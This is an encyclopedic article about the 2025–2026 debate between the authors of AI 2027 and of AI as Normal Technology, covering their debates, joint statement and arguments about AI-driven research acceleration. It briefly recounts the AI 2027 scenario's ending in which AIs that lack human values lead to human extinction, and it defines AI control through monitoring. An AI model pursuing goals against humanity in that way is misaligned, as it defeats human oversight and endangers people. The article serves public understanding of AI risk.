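# The debate between the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, 2025 to 2026

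## The two documents, their authors and the record of their exchanges

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, two long documents published in April 2025, started a public debate between their authors about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world and what governments should do in the meantime. *AI 2027* is a scenario about a fictional company whose AI takes over AI research and then surpasses people at almost everything, all within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, two Princeton computer scientists compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to arrive over decades. The two groups have since argued on podcasts and on stage, replied to each other in print and signed one joint statement.

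### Two publications, twelve days apart

Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published *AI 2027* online on 3 April 2025. The scenario is their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. They made it as concrete as they could, partly so that readers could check years later who had been right. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former researcher at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and founded the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that produced the scenario. In an earlier scenario, written in August 2021, he foresaw export controls on AI chips and $100 million training runs. Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a doctor and widely read blogger, volunteered to turn the group's material into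 a story.

The forecasters wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. To encourage public debate, they promised prizes for the best rival scenarios. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said they had tried to be as detailed as they could while remaining plausible, without making events too normal. He thought they should probably have included more "crazy" events, though critics would have singled those out.

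AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps on their own. They impress in demonstrations but often fail in use. By the end of that year a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is building the largest data centres in the world, with its rivals three to nine months behind. In 2027 its AI first automates coding. This speeds up research, which produces AIs that can do all of the research themselves, and those AIs produce superintelligence. The wider economy hardly changes until 2028, when the US government, afraid of losing to China, cuts regulation and lets AI run new factories. The story splits into two endings late in 2027, before that transformation begins. In the "race" ending, which the forecasters wrote first, the AIs do not share human values and humanity dies out. The forecasters then added a "slowdown" ending because they also wanted a more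 hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. In it, the AIs do share human values, and people live alongside systems far more capable than themselves. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a later interview with Kokotajlo, summed up the outcomes less hopefully, as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented all this as a prediction and said they were not recommending it. The title caused some confusion about dates, and in November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they thought most likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at every kind of task, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

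The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, on 15 April 2025. Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor is a doctoral student at the same centre and previously worked on AI at Facebook, according to the biographies in their newsletter. Their previous book, *AI Snake Oil* (2024), dealt with dubious and harmful uses of AI already on the market. They say that the new essay sets out a worldview and does not try to answer every counter-argument. It describes what they regard as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. They are expanding the essay into a book due in 2027.

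The essay has four parts. Part I argues that new AI methods, the products companies build with them and people's use of those products advance at different rates, and that use advances slowly. Part II describes a world with much more advanced AI in which people and organisations stay in charge and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. In Part III, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and AI that pursues the wrong goals, and argue that the right precautions look quite different once people stop picturing AI as a humanlike mind. In Part IV, they recommend that policymakers reduce uncertainty and build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and respond to unexpected harm, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do damage if AI turns out to be normal.

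Neither document was written in response to the other, and the timing was a coincidence. Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already met as opponents on Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), released in November 2024, which brought them together to look for common ground. After April 2025, commentators paired the two documents. By 3 June, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) was discussing them side by side, and the keynote *Understanding AI as a social technology* notes that Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* did the same. Alexander accepted the pairing. He wrote that circumstances had cast the groups as foils, one for fast AI and one for slow, and that the truth was "not quite that simple" but close. Narayanan and Kapoor have been less comfortable with it. They object to being placed at the sceptical end of a scale, since they compare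 AI to electricity in the second sentence of their essay. They also think that averaging the two positions risks producing an inconsistent one.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Both sides use a few technical terms, though they don't always give them the same weight. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. High scores can be misleading. For example, OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 reportedly did better than about 90% of people on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is very weak evidence of whether it can practise law.

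*Deployment* means a company putting an AI capability into a product people can use. *Diffusion* is the slower process by which people and organisations adopt the product and rearrange their work around it. A program that reads X-rays is deployed on the day a hospital can buy it, while its diffusion includes retraining staff, changing the rota and arguing over who is liable for a missed tumour.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. The forecasters expect this loop to lead to an *intelligence explosion*, a very rapid gain in capability. *Superintelligence* usually means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo has sometimes used a weaker definition, AI that is even slightly better than the best humans at every task that matters, and the difference caused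 trouble in one of the debates below. *Takeoff* is the period between AI that automates AI research and superintelligence, and a fast takeoff lasts months or a few years.

*Alignment* means training an AI to behave in line with human values and expectations. *Control* means limiting the harm an AI can do, whatever its aims, by auditing it, monitoring it and restricting what it can access. Most banks use something like both when they hire honest cashiers (alignment) and count the tills every evening (control).

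### What they chose to argue about in person

Lifland and Kapoor met on 6 May 2025, three weeks after the essay came out, at an event held by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and moderated by McKenna Fitzgerald. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish wrote that their main disagreement was over whether AI that becomes more capable must also become more powerful, in which case people might fail to control it. They also disagreed about the future of work. Kapoor expected many jobs to shift towards checking and supervising what AI produces. Lifland thought this stage would be brief, because AIs would soon supervise other AIs better than people could. He granted that Kapoor's gradual future was plausible, but thought it much more likely that an AI remote worker, far faster than a human one, would arrive soon. They agreed that AGI would not arrive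 overnight. Both also wanted more transparency about what AI models can do, and a government better prepared for shocks such as sudden job losses.

The fullest record of the exchanges is Bankless' *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?*, a debate between Narayanan and Kokotajlo released on 4 June 2025. (The transcript swaps the two guests' names, so Narayanan's remarks appear under "Daniel".) Kokotajlo began by asking where Narayanan's scenario would diverge from *AI 2027* if he had a spare year to write one. Narayanan declined to pick one path, saying that too much depends on human choices, but said that 2027 would look more or less like 2025. Kokotajlo said he thought so too. In his scenario, the changes of 2027 take place inside the AI companies, and the rest of the world feels them from 2028. An ordinary-looking 2027 therefore cannot settle the debate by itself. They disagreed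 about the next stage: Kokotajlo expected superintelligence to automate the whole economy in about a year, while Narayanan was thinking in decades.

They spent much of the hour on superintelligence. When Kokotajlo offered his lower bar, Narayanan asked why AI only a little better than people should cause a dramatic acceleration. Kokotajlo asked him to imagine that a million aliens landed, each slightly better than the best human at everything, and that their numbers doubled every six months. Within a few years, he said, they would rival humanity. Narayanan replied that people could choose not to let AI systems multiply and act unsupervised in that way.

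They then discussed where and when to intervene. Narayanan favored intervening through the hospitals, banks and law firms that use AI, and cited a Canadian ruling that made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's bad advice. Kokotajlo wanted to act before any company had superintelligence, because he thought the companies would afterwards persuade the government that caution meant losing to China. He acknowledged that his greatest worry about *AI 2027* was that it might help bring about the race it describes. Narayanan conceded that if very powerful AI did arrive by 2027, his side would be "massively wrong" on timelines, and that the world would be in a bad place if research on control had not also sped up.

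Kokotajlo and Kapoor have debated at least twice. Alexander's reply to the essay mentions a first debate, from the spring or summer of 2025. The second took place in San Francisco at a live recording of the podcast Hard Fork (2026), which released it on 19 June 2026. Kapoor argued there that AI will spread through society as earlier technologies did, while Kokotajlo argued that an unprecedented acceleration is imminent.

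A fifth conversation involved only one side of the debate. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 dialogue in the magazine *Asterisk*, Narayanan spoke with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk who did not work on *AI 2027*. Cotra shares the forecasters' concern that AI companies might apply AI almost entirely to their own research, so that the outside world feels the effects late and all at once. She asked Narayanan what evidence would change his mind. He named AI that learns in games and simulations and then copes with messy real tasks. He also said his views would change substantially if there were proof that AI companies were handing broad decisions, including decisions about large sums of money, to their own systems.

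### Replies in print, and a drift apart

Only two of the written pieces are direct replies. Alexander wrote the first, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He began it in July 2025 and published it before 9 September, when the other side responded. He disputes six claims that he finds in *AI as Normal Technology*: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control suffices without alignment, that "speculative" risks deserve a lower priority, and that distant risks need no preparation yet. He thinks the deepest disagreement is over recursive self-improvement, which the group expected within two to ten years.

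Narayanan and Kapoor answered a few of Alexander's points in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They thought he had mostly talked past them, and they refused to write a point-by-point rebuttal because they would probably do the same to him. Recursive self-improvement is not a crux for them, they wrote, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the AI. They preferred moderated conversation and had done eight to ten rounds of it in the previous year. The published debates are evidently only some of these rounds.

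Two months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a list of shared views. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen also signed it, but Alexander and Dean did not.

In 2026 the two sides rarely addressed each other directly, except on stage at Hard Fork. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025, revised its forecasts several times and, on 9 July, released *AI 2040: Plan A*. This second scenario recommends that the United States and China strike a verified deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to argue against extraordinary government intervention, but they were answering the journalist Derek Thompson. Their August essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*,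 comes closest to addressing the forecasters' central claim. It uses two case studies to test whether AI is close to automating AI research.

| Date | Exchange | Participants and format | Main question | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Nov 2024 | Undark | Kokotajlo, Narayanan; podcast | Will AI kill us all? | Precursor |
| 6 May 2025 | Americans for Responsible Innovation | Lifland, Kapoor; moderated debate | Upheaval within years, or change over a generation? | Direct exchange |
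| 4 June 2025 | Bankless | Kokotajlo, Narayanan; podcast debate | Is AI a normal technology? | Direct exchange |
| Spring or summer 2025 | First Kokotajlo–Kapoor debate | Kokotajlo, Kapoor; debate | Which account of AI's future is right? | Direct exchange |
| 2025 | Cotra and Narayanan | Written dialogue in *Asterisk* | Does the outside world limit AI's speed? | Parallel |
| July to early Sept 2025 | AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* | Alexander for the forecasters; essay | Are six claims in the essay wrong? | Direct reply |
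| 9 Sept 2025 | *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* | Narayanan, Kapoor; essay | What does "normal" mean? | Partial reply |
| 12 Nov 2025 | Kapoor and colleagues | Three forecasters, Kapoor, Narayanan; joint statement | What do both sides accept? | Joint |
| 12 Feb 2026 | AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* | Lifland, Kokotajlo; essay | How has the scenario fared so far? | Parallel |
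| 21 May 2026 | Kapoor and Narayanan, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* | Essay | Restrict AI, or build resilience? | Reply to Thompson |
| 19 June 2026 | Hard Fork | Kokotajlo, Kapoor; live podcast | Gradual spread or sudden acceleration? | Direct exchange |
| 9 July 2026 | AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* | Kokotajlo and five co-authors; scenario | What should governments do? | Parallel |
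| Aug 2026 | *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* | Narayanan, Kapoor; essay | Is AI close to automating AI research? | Parallel |
| 30 Sept 2026 | Senate testimony | Kokotajlo; subcommittee hearing | What should Congress know about AI? | Parallel |

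## What each side claims, and what would count as being wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things when they call AI normal technology. They describe present-day AI as a tool under human control. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, with effects that build up over decades. And they recommend that people treat it as a tool and keep control of it, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they contrast this view with a tendency they see in both utopians and doomsayers to treat AI as something like a separate species.

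The word "normal" misled many readers, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* Narayanan and Kapoor restated the thesis as a claim about the long causal chain between a gain in AI capability and its effect on society. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when companies develop it, so individuals, organisations and governments get many chances to shape the result. They also argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, where an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) gave the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. The thesis therefore doesn't require AI progress to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep rising, and think their argument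 would hold however much progress in AI methods sped up.

The AI 2027 forecasters see current AI as a forerunner of much stronger systems. They predict that within two to ten years AI will start improving itself, and that the resulting models will make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI cannot do irrelevant. They recommend that governments weigh every trade-off over AI knowing that it may be the greatest challenge humanity has faced. Their causal chain is much shorter than Narayanan and Kapoor's. In the AI Futures Project reply, Alexander wrote that most of their case rests on adoption by the AI companies, the government and the military. In this account, the companies use AI to speed up their own research until they have superintelligence, which can then help to clear outside obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. The forecasters expect a capable enough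 AI to get round these outside limits, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to hold.

Neither side predicts a sudden jump. Alexander agreed that progress would be gradual in the mathematical sense, but compared it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

### Normal until strong AGI

In November 2025 five of the authors signed a conditional agreement, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its first two points are that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. The signatories use "strong AGI" to mean something like "humans in the cloud". Such systems would learn, adapt, cope with new situations, work on their own and coordinate with each other at least as well as top humans, and could do virtually everything people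 can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply.

Both points rest on the idea that, until strong AGI arrives, people can probably switch to another task when a machine takes over part of their work. Likewise, if AI automates one part of research, another part becomes the bottleneck, and overall progress speeds up only modestly. Strong AGI would end this pattern because, by definition, it would also be better than people at switching to the new tasks. The forecasters added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI if it takes a long time to get from matching top people at most jobs to matching them at nearly all.

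Given that definition, it is unsurprising that everyone signed. The two sides now disagree about whether anyone will soon build a machine that could replace people at everything, and by what route, but not about whether such a machine would be normal. The forecasters think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade, with progress accelerating sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor don't believe a company can produce it in the lab, for example by making language models bigger. They think it would take a feedback loop with the real world, which would determine the pace of progress. If strong AGI came gradually by that route, their framework might remain useful, though they consider that outcome too distant to plan for.

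The signatories don't say whether "developed and deployed" includes AI that is used only inside the company that built it. The AI that worries the forecasters most would at first be used only in this way.

Another reason Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that strong AGI will emerge from a lab is that they regard AGI as a joint property of an AI system and its environment. *AGI is not a milestone* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) discusses OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They argued that no test of an isolated system could establish this, because it is a fact about the world. For example, however able an AI is, it cannot do a medical researcher's job if that requires large experiments on people and society won't let it run them. They see similar obstacles, usually less extreme, in virtually every occupation. They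 conclude that people could recognise AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of it would give businesses and governments no reason to act. In Seoul, Narayanan agreed in one sense with those who say AGI is already here. He thinks existing models could transform the economy, but that organisations will need a couple of decades to adapt to them.

This argument is more persuasive about medicine than about AI research. A foreign surgeon without a local licence cannot operate but still has the skill, and a hospital with looser rules could use it immediately. AI companies are roughly like that hospital. As Alexander pointed out, they face little regulation, know how to use AI better than anyone and adopt their own latest models quickly. Laws and habits would do little to stop them from using an AI that could do the research. Narayanan and Kapoor would need to identify another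 obstacle, and in the joint statement they propose a lack of real-world data.

### Whether the normal-technology thesis can fail

One objection is that the thesis is too weak to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They wrote that many readers find it "almost tautological", and that anyone who shares their causal picture already subscribes to it. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, which praises the essay, shows how much "normal" can cover. Speculative bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, arms races between attackers and defenders, and a dangerous early period before regulation catches up have all been normal in the history of technology, so AI could bring all of them and still be normal. New model releases don't test the thesis either. When some readers became more sympathetic to it after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, Narayanan and Kapoor told them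 that this was no reason to do so, and that a breakthrough the next day would be no reason to turn against it.

They reply that a claim can seem obvious to those who hold it and still contradict what others believe. This seems right, because the thesis rules out the world the forecasters expect, in which AI overcomes the limits that society and nature place on it by improving its own design. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed a great deal but never turned themselves into fighter jets.

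Narayanan and Kapoor also say that they could be wrong, and that if so they would probably be wrong "wholesale", since the parts of their worldview depend on each other. According to the joint statement, strong AGI within the decade would mean that their view had failed or stopped being useful. A footnote in their guide says that recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that they are wrong. Narayanan gave this more prominence in 2026. He told his Seoul audience that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He later wrote that a fully closed loop of self-improvement is where human agency over AI could break down. In the 2025 guide, by contrast, he and Kapoor had said that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself. Narayanan still maintains that nothing a company achieves in a lab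 will suddenly put everyone out of work.

The prescriptive part of the thesis is harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are prescribing as much as predicting, and they accept that human choices could lead to many futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. A defender could therefore blame any catastrophe on people ignoring good advice. To avoid this, Narayanan and Kapoor have to stand by their causal claim that better AI design alone cannot overcome the external limits.

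The AI 2027 forecasters give their dates as probabilities, so no single outcome can refute them. But they thought strong AGI was more likely than not by late 2035, and if it hasn't arrived by then, people would have reason to trust them less. Their claim that automating AI research would speed up AI progress is easier to refute. It would be wrong if an AI company handed all of its research to AI and its models then improved no faster than before.

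Most of the evidence people cite in the meantime fits both accounts. Thompson observed in May 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5% and radiologists' jobs and wages were still rising. That looks like normal technology, but the wider economy hardly changes before 2028 in *AI 2027* either. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician found with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026, and notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024. The forecasters can claim this as support, but Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they never expected capabilities to stall.

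In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop with Nicholas Carlini, who later wrote the first draft of the joint statement. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none. The statement's signatories have since been working on measurements that could show early which future is coming.

### The quarrel over scenarios

The forecasters think a view about the future should include dates and odds. Alexander complained that his group had never got Narayanan and Kapoor to say how likely transformative AI was by any given year. He instead guessed their timescale from their comparison between predicting what follows advanced AI and predicting electricity at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. Industrialisation and electrification were some 50 to 100 years apart, so he used that range, but he couldn't tell whether they would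 also accept 25 years or 200.

Narayanan and Kapoor remember the same conversations differently. In their account, they say that 2027 will look much like 2025, and the forecasters then press them about 2035 or 2045 and treat the lack of an answer as a defect in the framework. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that writing such scenarios makes sense only within the forecasters' worldview, in which AI's effects follow mainly from its capabilities, so that a good forecaster of capabilities can predict the effects too. If the effects depend instead on what institutions and voters decide, the possibilities soon multiply too much for a scenario to be useful. As evidence, they cite Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, whose technical predictions they call "eerily accurate". They say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in conversation with one of them.

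Narayanan and Kapoor are also suspicious of the questions forecasters choose. A forecasting question needs an unambiguous answer, which pushes people towards narrow milestones. Their example is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where users gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they think reveals very little about AI's effect on the world.

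These are good reasons to distrust a detailed story about 2035, but weaker reasons to give no dates at all, since a "median outcome" without a date is hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor do give some dates. In the Asterisk statement, published after Alexander's complaint, they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. This is a bold forecast that could be proved wrong well before the 50 years are up.

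Narayanan and Kapoor complain that Alexander "talks past" them, partly because he gives more weight to recursive self-improvement than they do, though he had noticed this difference himself and called the subject "something of a sideshow" in their essay. Their other, more revealing example is their prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander answered that evolution on the savanna had not selected people for forecasting, so there was no reason to think they had reached the limit of that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor found this baffling, because they had argued at length that human ability depends on learning and tools, including AI, and hardly at all on biology. They asked whether he supposed they thought a time traveller from the savanna could predict an election.

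The complaint is only partly fair, because Alexander also wrote about tools. He described how statistical methods and better ways of pooling judgments had improved forecasting within a generation, and took this to show that the current best can be exceeded. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the same history supported their view, because the improvement came from people using the tools. Even with that misunderstanding cleared up, the two sides disagree about whether people working with AI can keep up with AI working alone.

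### Third positions

Several writers have rejected the choice between the two accounts. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, sympathised with Narayanan and Kapoor but objected to the word "normal" because it implies that AI will behave in ways people already understand. Narayanan and Kapoor have since partly conceded the point, writing that powerful technologies usually have unpredictable social effects and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

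The political scientist Henry Farrell goes further in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. He compares large language models to markets and bureaucracies, vast, impersonal systems that condense what many people know into something others can act on. Markets do this with prices, bureaucracies with categories, and language models with written culture. Borrowing from the statistician Cosma Shalizi, he describes the period since the Industrial Revolution as a slow "singularity", in which technology and society have repeatedly remade each other. He insists that his view is not a compromise between the two accounts, although he finds it much easier to get to from normal technology. He criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for having, as computer scientists, few specific arguments about AI's social consequences.

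Farrell's proposal is useful for asking who gains and who loses as AI spreads, though he admits that the social sciences are not ready to answer. But it gives little help in judging whether AI could automate AI research in the next few years. If that happened, it would count against his slow singularity as much as against normal technology.

Williams, a philosopher, stays closer to the original argument. He splits the forecasters' outlook into three predictions: imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation. Each, he notes, combines a direction with a speed and scale. He is sceptical of the speed and scale, but he thinks that the best sceptical arguments don't refute the direction and that sceptics must accept that the forecasters may be right. He counts Narayanan among the responsible sceptics, although Narayanan and Kapoor do dispute the direction on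 one point, because they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. Williams therefore holds a consistent third position, that superintelligence is a meaningful prospect but will probably come later and less dramatically than the forecasters think.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not deny that such positions can exist. In their guide, they call a middle ground "surprisingly hard" to work out and suggest that some readers may find that the normal technology view already is one. They also say that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, and that a reader can accept one set without the other. So someone could expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and still doubt that people can control it without alignment.

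People can also be unsure which worldview is right without blending the two. In November 2026, Kokotajlo discussed the future with Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought the gap was not huge, and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

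Narayanan and Kapoor have stopped using a single scale. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a new research organisation and placed it high on both axes of a chart: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way. They put many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics in the corner for people who see the power but neglect the bottlenecks. The forecasters would not fit easily there, since Alexander acknowledged that building robots and refitting factories would be harder than adopting AI in an office, though he expected AI to help overcome those barriers. There is room for intermediate positions on how much AI can help.

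## Whether AI that does AI research leads to superintelligence

The forecasters' case for a fast takeoff depends on recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines this strictly as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that the outcome was not inevitable. The forecasters' case doesn't require full automation at the start. In their account, AI speeds up research while people still do much of it, and this brings full automation closer.

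*AI 2027* describes a five-step path from coding assistants to superintelligence. First, an AI company automates coding. Its AIs then acquire "research taste", the forecasters' term for skill at choosing experiments worth running and drawing the right conclusions from them. Together, these abilities speed up research. Faster research sooner produces better AIs that do research, and they speed it up further. After enough rounds, the company has superintelligence.

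The takeoff forecast, a technical supplement to the scenario, assigns a multiplier to each milestone. The multiplier is how many times faster the company improves its algorithms with the AI's help than without it.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the company's best engineer but much faster and in many copies | 5 |
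| Superhuman AI Researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best human researchers | 250 |
| Superintelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks, much better than the best humans | 2,000 |

A company with a multiplier of 25 would make two years of ordinary progress in a month, and with a multiplier of 2,000 it would make five years' worth in a day. The multipliers are the forecasters' judgements, and nobody has yet been able to measure the higher ones.

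The multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress. Companies also improve their AI by training it with more computing power, or compute, and cleverer researchers cannot produce chips at will. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of AI progress since 2020 to better algorithms. By that estimate, if algorithms improved ten times as fast, AI as a whole would improve about five times as fast, even if the supply of compute stayed flat.

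### The work that AI leaves over

How much research speeds up depends heavily on what people still have to do. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times faster, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole then goes 1/((1−p)+p/s) times faster, a relationship that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. For an AI that works 20 times faster than people (s = 20), it gives these results:

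| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed-up | Limit if the AI worked instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |

As long as people still do half the work of AI research, a better AI speeds it up very little. But raising AI's share of the work from 90% to 99% more than doubles the speed.

Both sides have applied their view of the remaining share to the same chart, in which Anthropic sorted its research and development tasks by how far AI had automated them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, extended the chart's trend and got a Superhuman AI Researcher in late 2027. By their definition, a company at that point would rather have its AIs and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. People would then be contributing little that the company needed.

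Narayanan read the chart differently. He pointed out that the highest level of automation, which seems to mean full autonomy on a task, still stood at zero. More importantly, he thinks tasks are the wrong thing to count. He argued that companies can give AI any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, but that this leaves the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is essential and hard to formalise. He therefore expects no discontinuity even if AI does 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs. He also wants this bottleneck to remain, because it gives people points at which to oversee the process.

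People at the AI companies do currently seem to pass work to machines and check what comes back. Whether this arrangement lasts depends on whether the work between tasks is different in kind or just work that the companies have not yet learned to specify. Narayanan's argument holds only if it is different in kind, and he has not said how one could tell in advance.

The formula also leaves out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run. A researcher who needs a week of compute for an experiment gains little from thinking faster during that week. The forecasters answer that better researchers get more out of the same compute, for example by running fewer, better-chosen experiments.

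### Coding

Neither side disputes that AI is taking over the coding. Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* announced an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

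In a November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which is the running of finished models. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so these figures are weak evidence about the work they kept for themselves.

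Narayanan objects that coding was never the main constraint. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, his keynote in Seoul, he divided software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something the engineers can be accountable for. He estimated that writing and debugging make up perhaps a third of the work. By the formula above, even instant coding would then make the whole job only 1.5 times faster. He also points to the many software teams that now have AI write nearly all their code. By his account, they ship moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users and new problems of code quality and burnout.

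This is a strong argument against expecting an intelligence explosion from coding alone, but AI 2027 doesn't predict one either. Its superhuman coder works many times faster than the best engineer, yet speeds up AI research only fivefold. In its forecast, an explosion also requires the AI to acquire judgement.

### Research judgement

Narayanan told his audience in Seoul that AI is still much better at tasks whose results can be checked automatically. He said near-term self-improvement might therefore make models much faster and more efficient without making them more creative. Creativity is hard to train for partly because nobody has a clear test of it.

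Narayanan offered some hypotheses about what AI lacks. People seem to build complex ideas out of a small stock of basic ones, and their limited memory may help by forcing them to represent problems efficiently. They also improve those representations while they work, which is why it can help to sleep on a problem. Current AI systems don't improve their representations this way, and he found that researchers on continual learning, who try to make models learn after training, had mostly worked on stopping them from forgetting. He stressed that these hypotheses needed testing.

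His own team has been running such a test. They give an AI agent a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem that human researchers have already solved and written up but not yet published, so the agent cannot look up the answer. The people judging its work have thought about the problem for months. Narayanan later reported that the agents fell short in creativity and judgement, among other things. He acknowledged that AI might overcome these limits soon, and he did not base his argument about Anthropic's chart on them.

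The forecasters rate AI's research taste more highly, though they infer it from a model. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model that fit the latest estimate of how much AI is speeding up research. In the median run, AI's research taste matched a median researcher's in September 2026. A simpler method, which extends the recent trend in a straight line, gave a date of July or September 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the inputs.

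These results are based on how fast AI has been improving overall, not on observations of an AI choosing experiments, so they are weaker evidence about judgement than the test by Narayanan's team. Taste, as the forecasters define it, may also be only part of judgement. An AI could be excellent at choosing the next experiment but poor at noticing that the project should be about something else.

### Whether research as a whole is speeding up

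More research does not necessarily mean more progress. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that the number of AI papers was doubling in under two years, but doubted that the field's central ideas were changing any faster. AI researchers have a history of crowding into popular approaches. For decades most of them neglected neural networks, the basis of current systems, and for most of the last decade they have concentrated on one design, the transformer, despite its well-known weaknesses.

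Narayanan and Kapoor drew on a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects. They found that in fields with more papers, new ideas are less likely to gain wide attention. Narayanan has since extended this worry to AI researchers. He argues that if they all use the same few models, their ideas will become more alike, so each researcher may produce more while the field as a whole advances more slowly.

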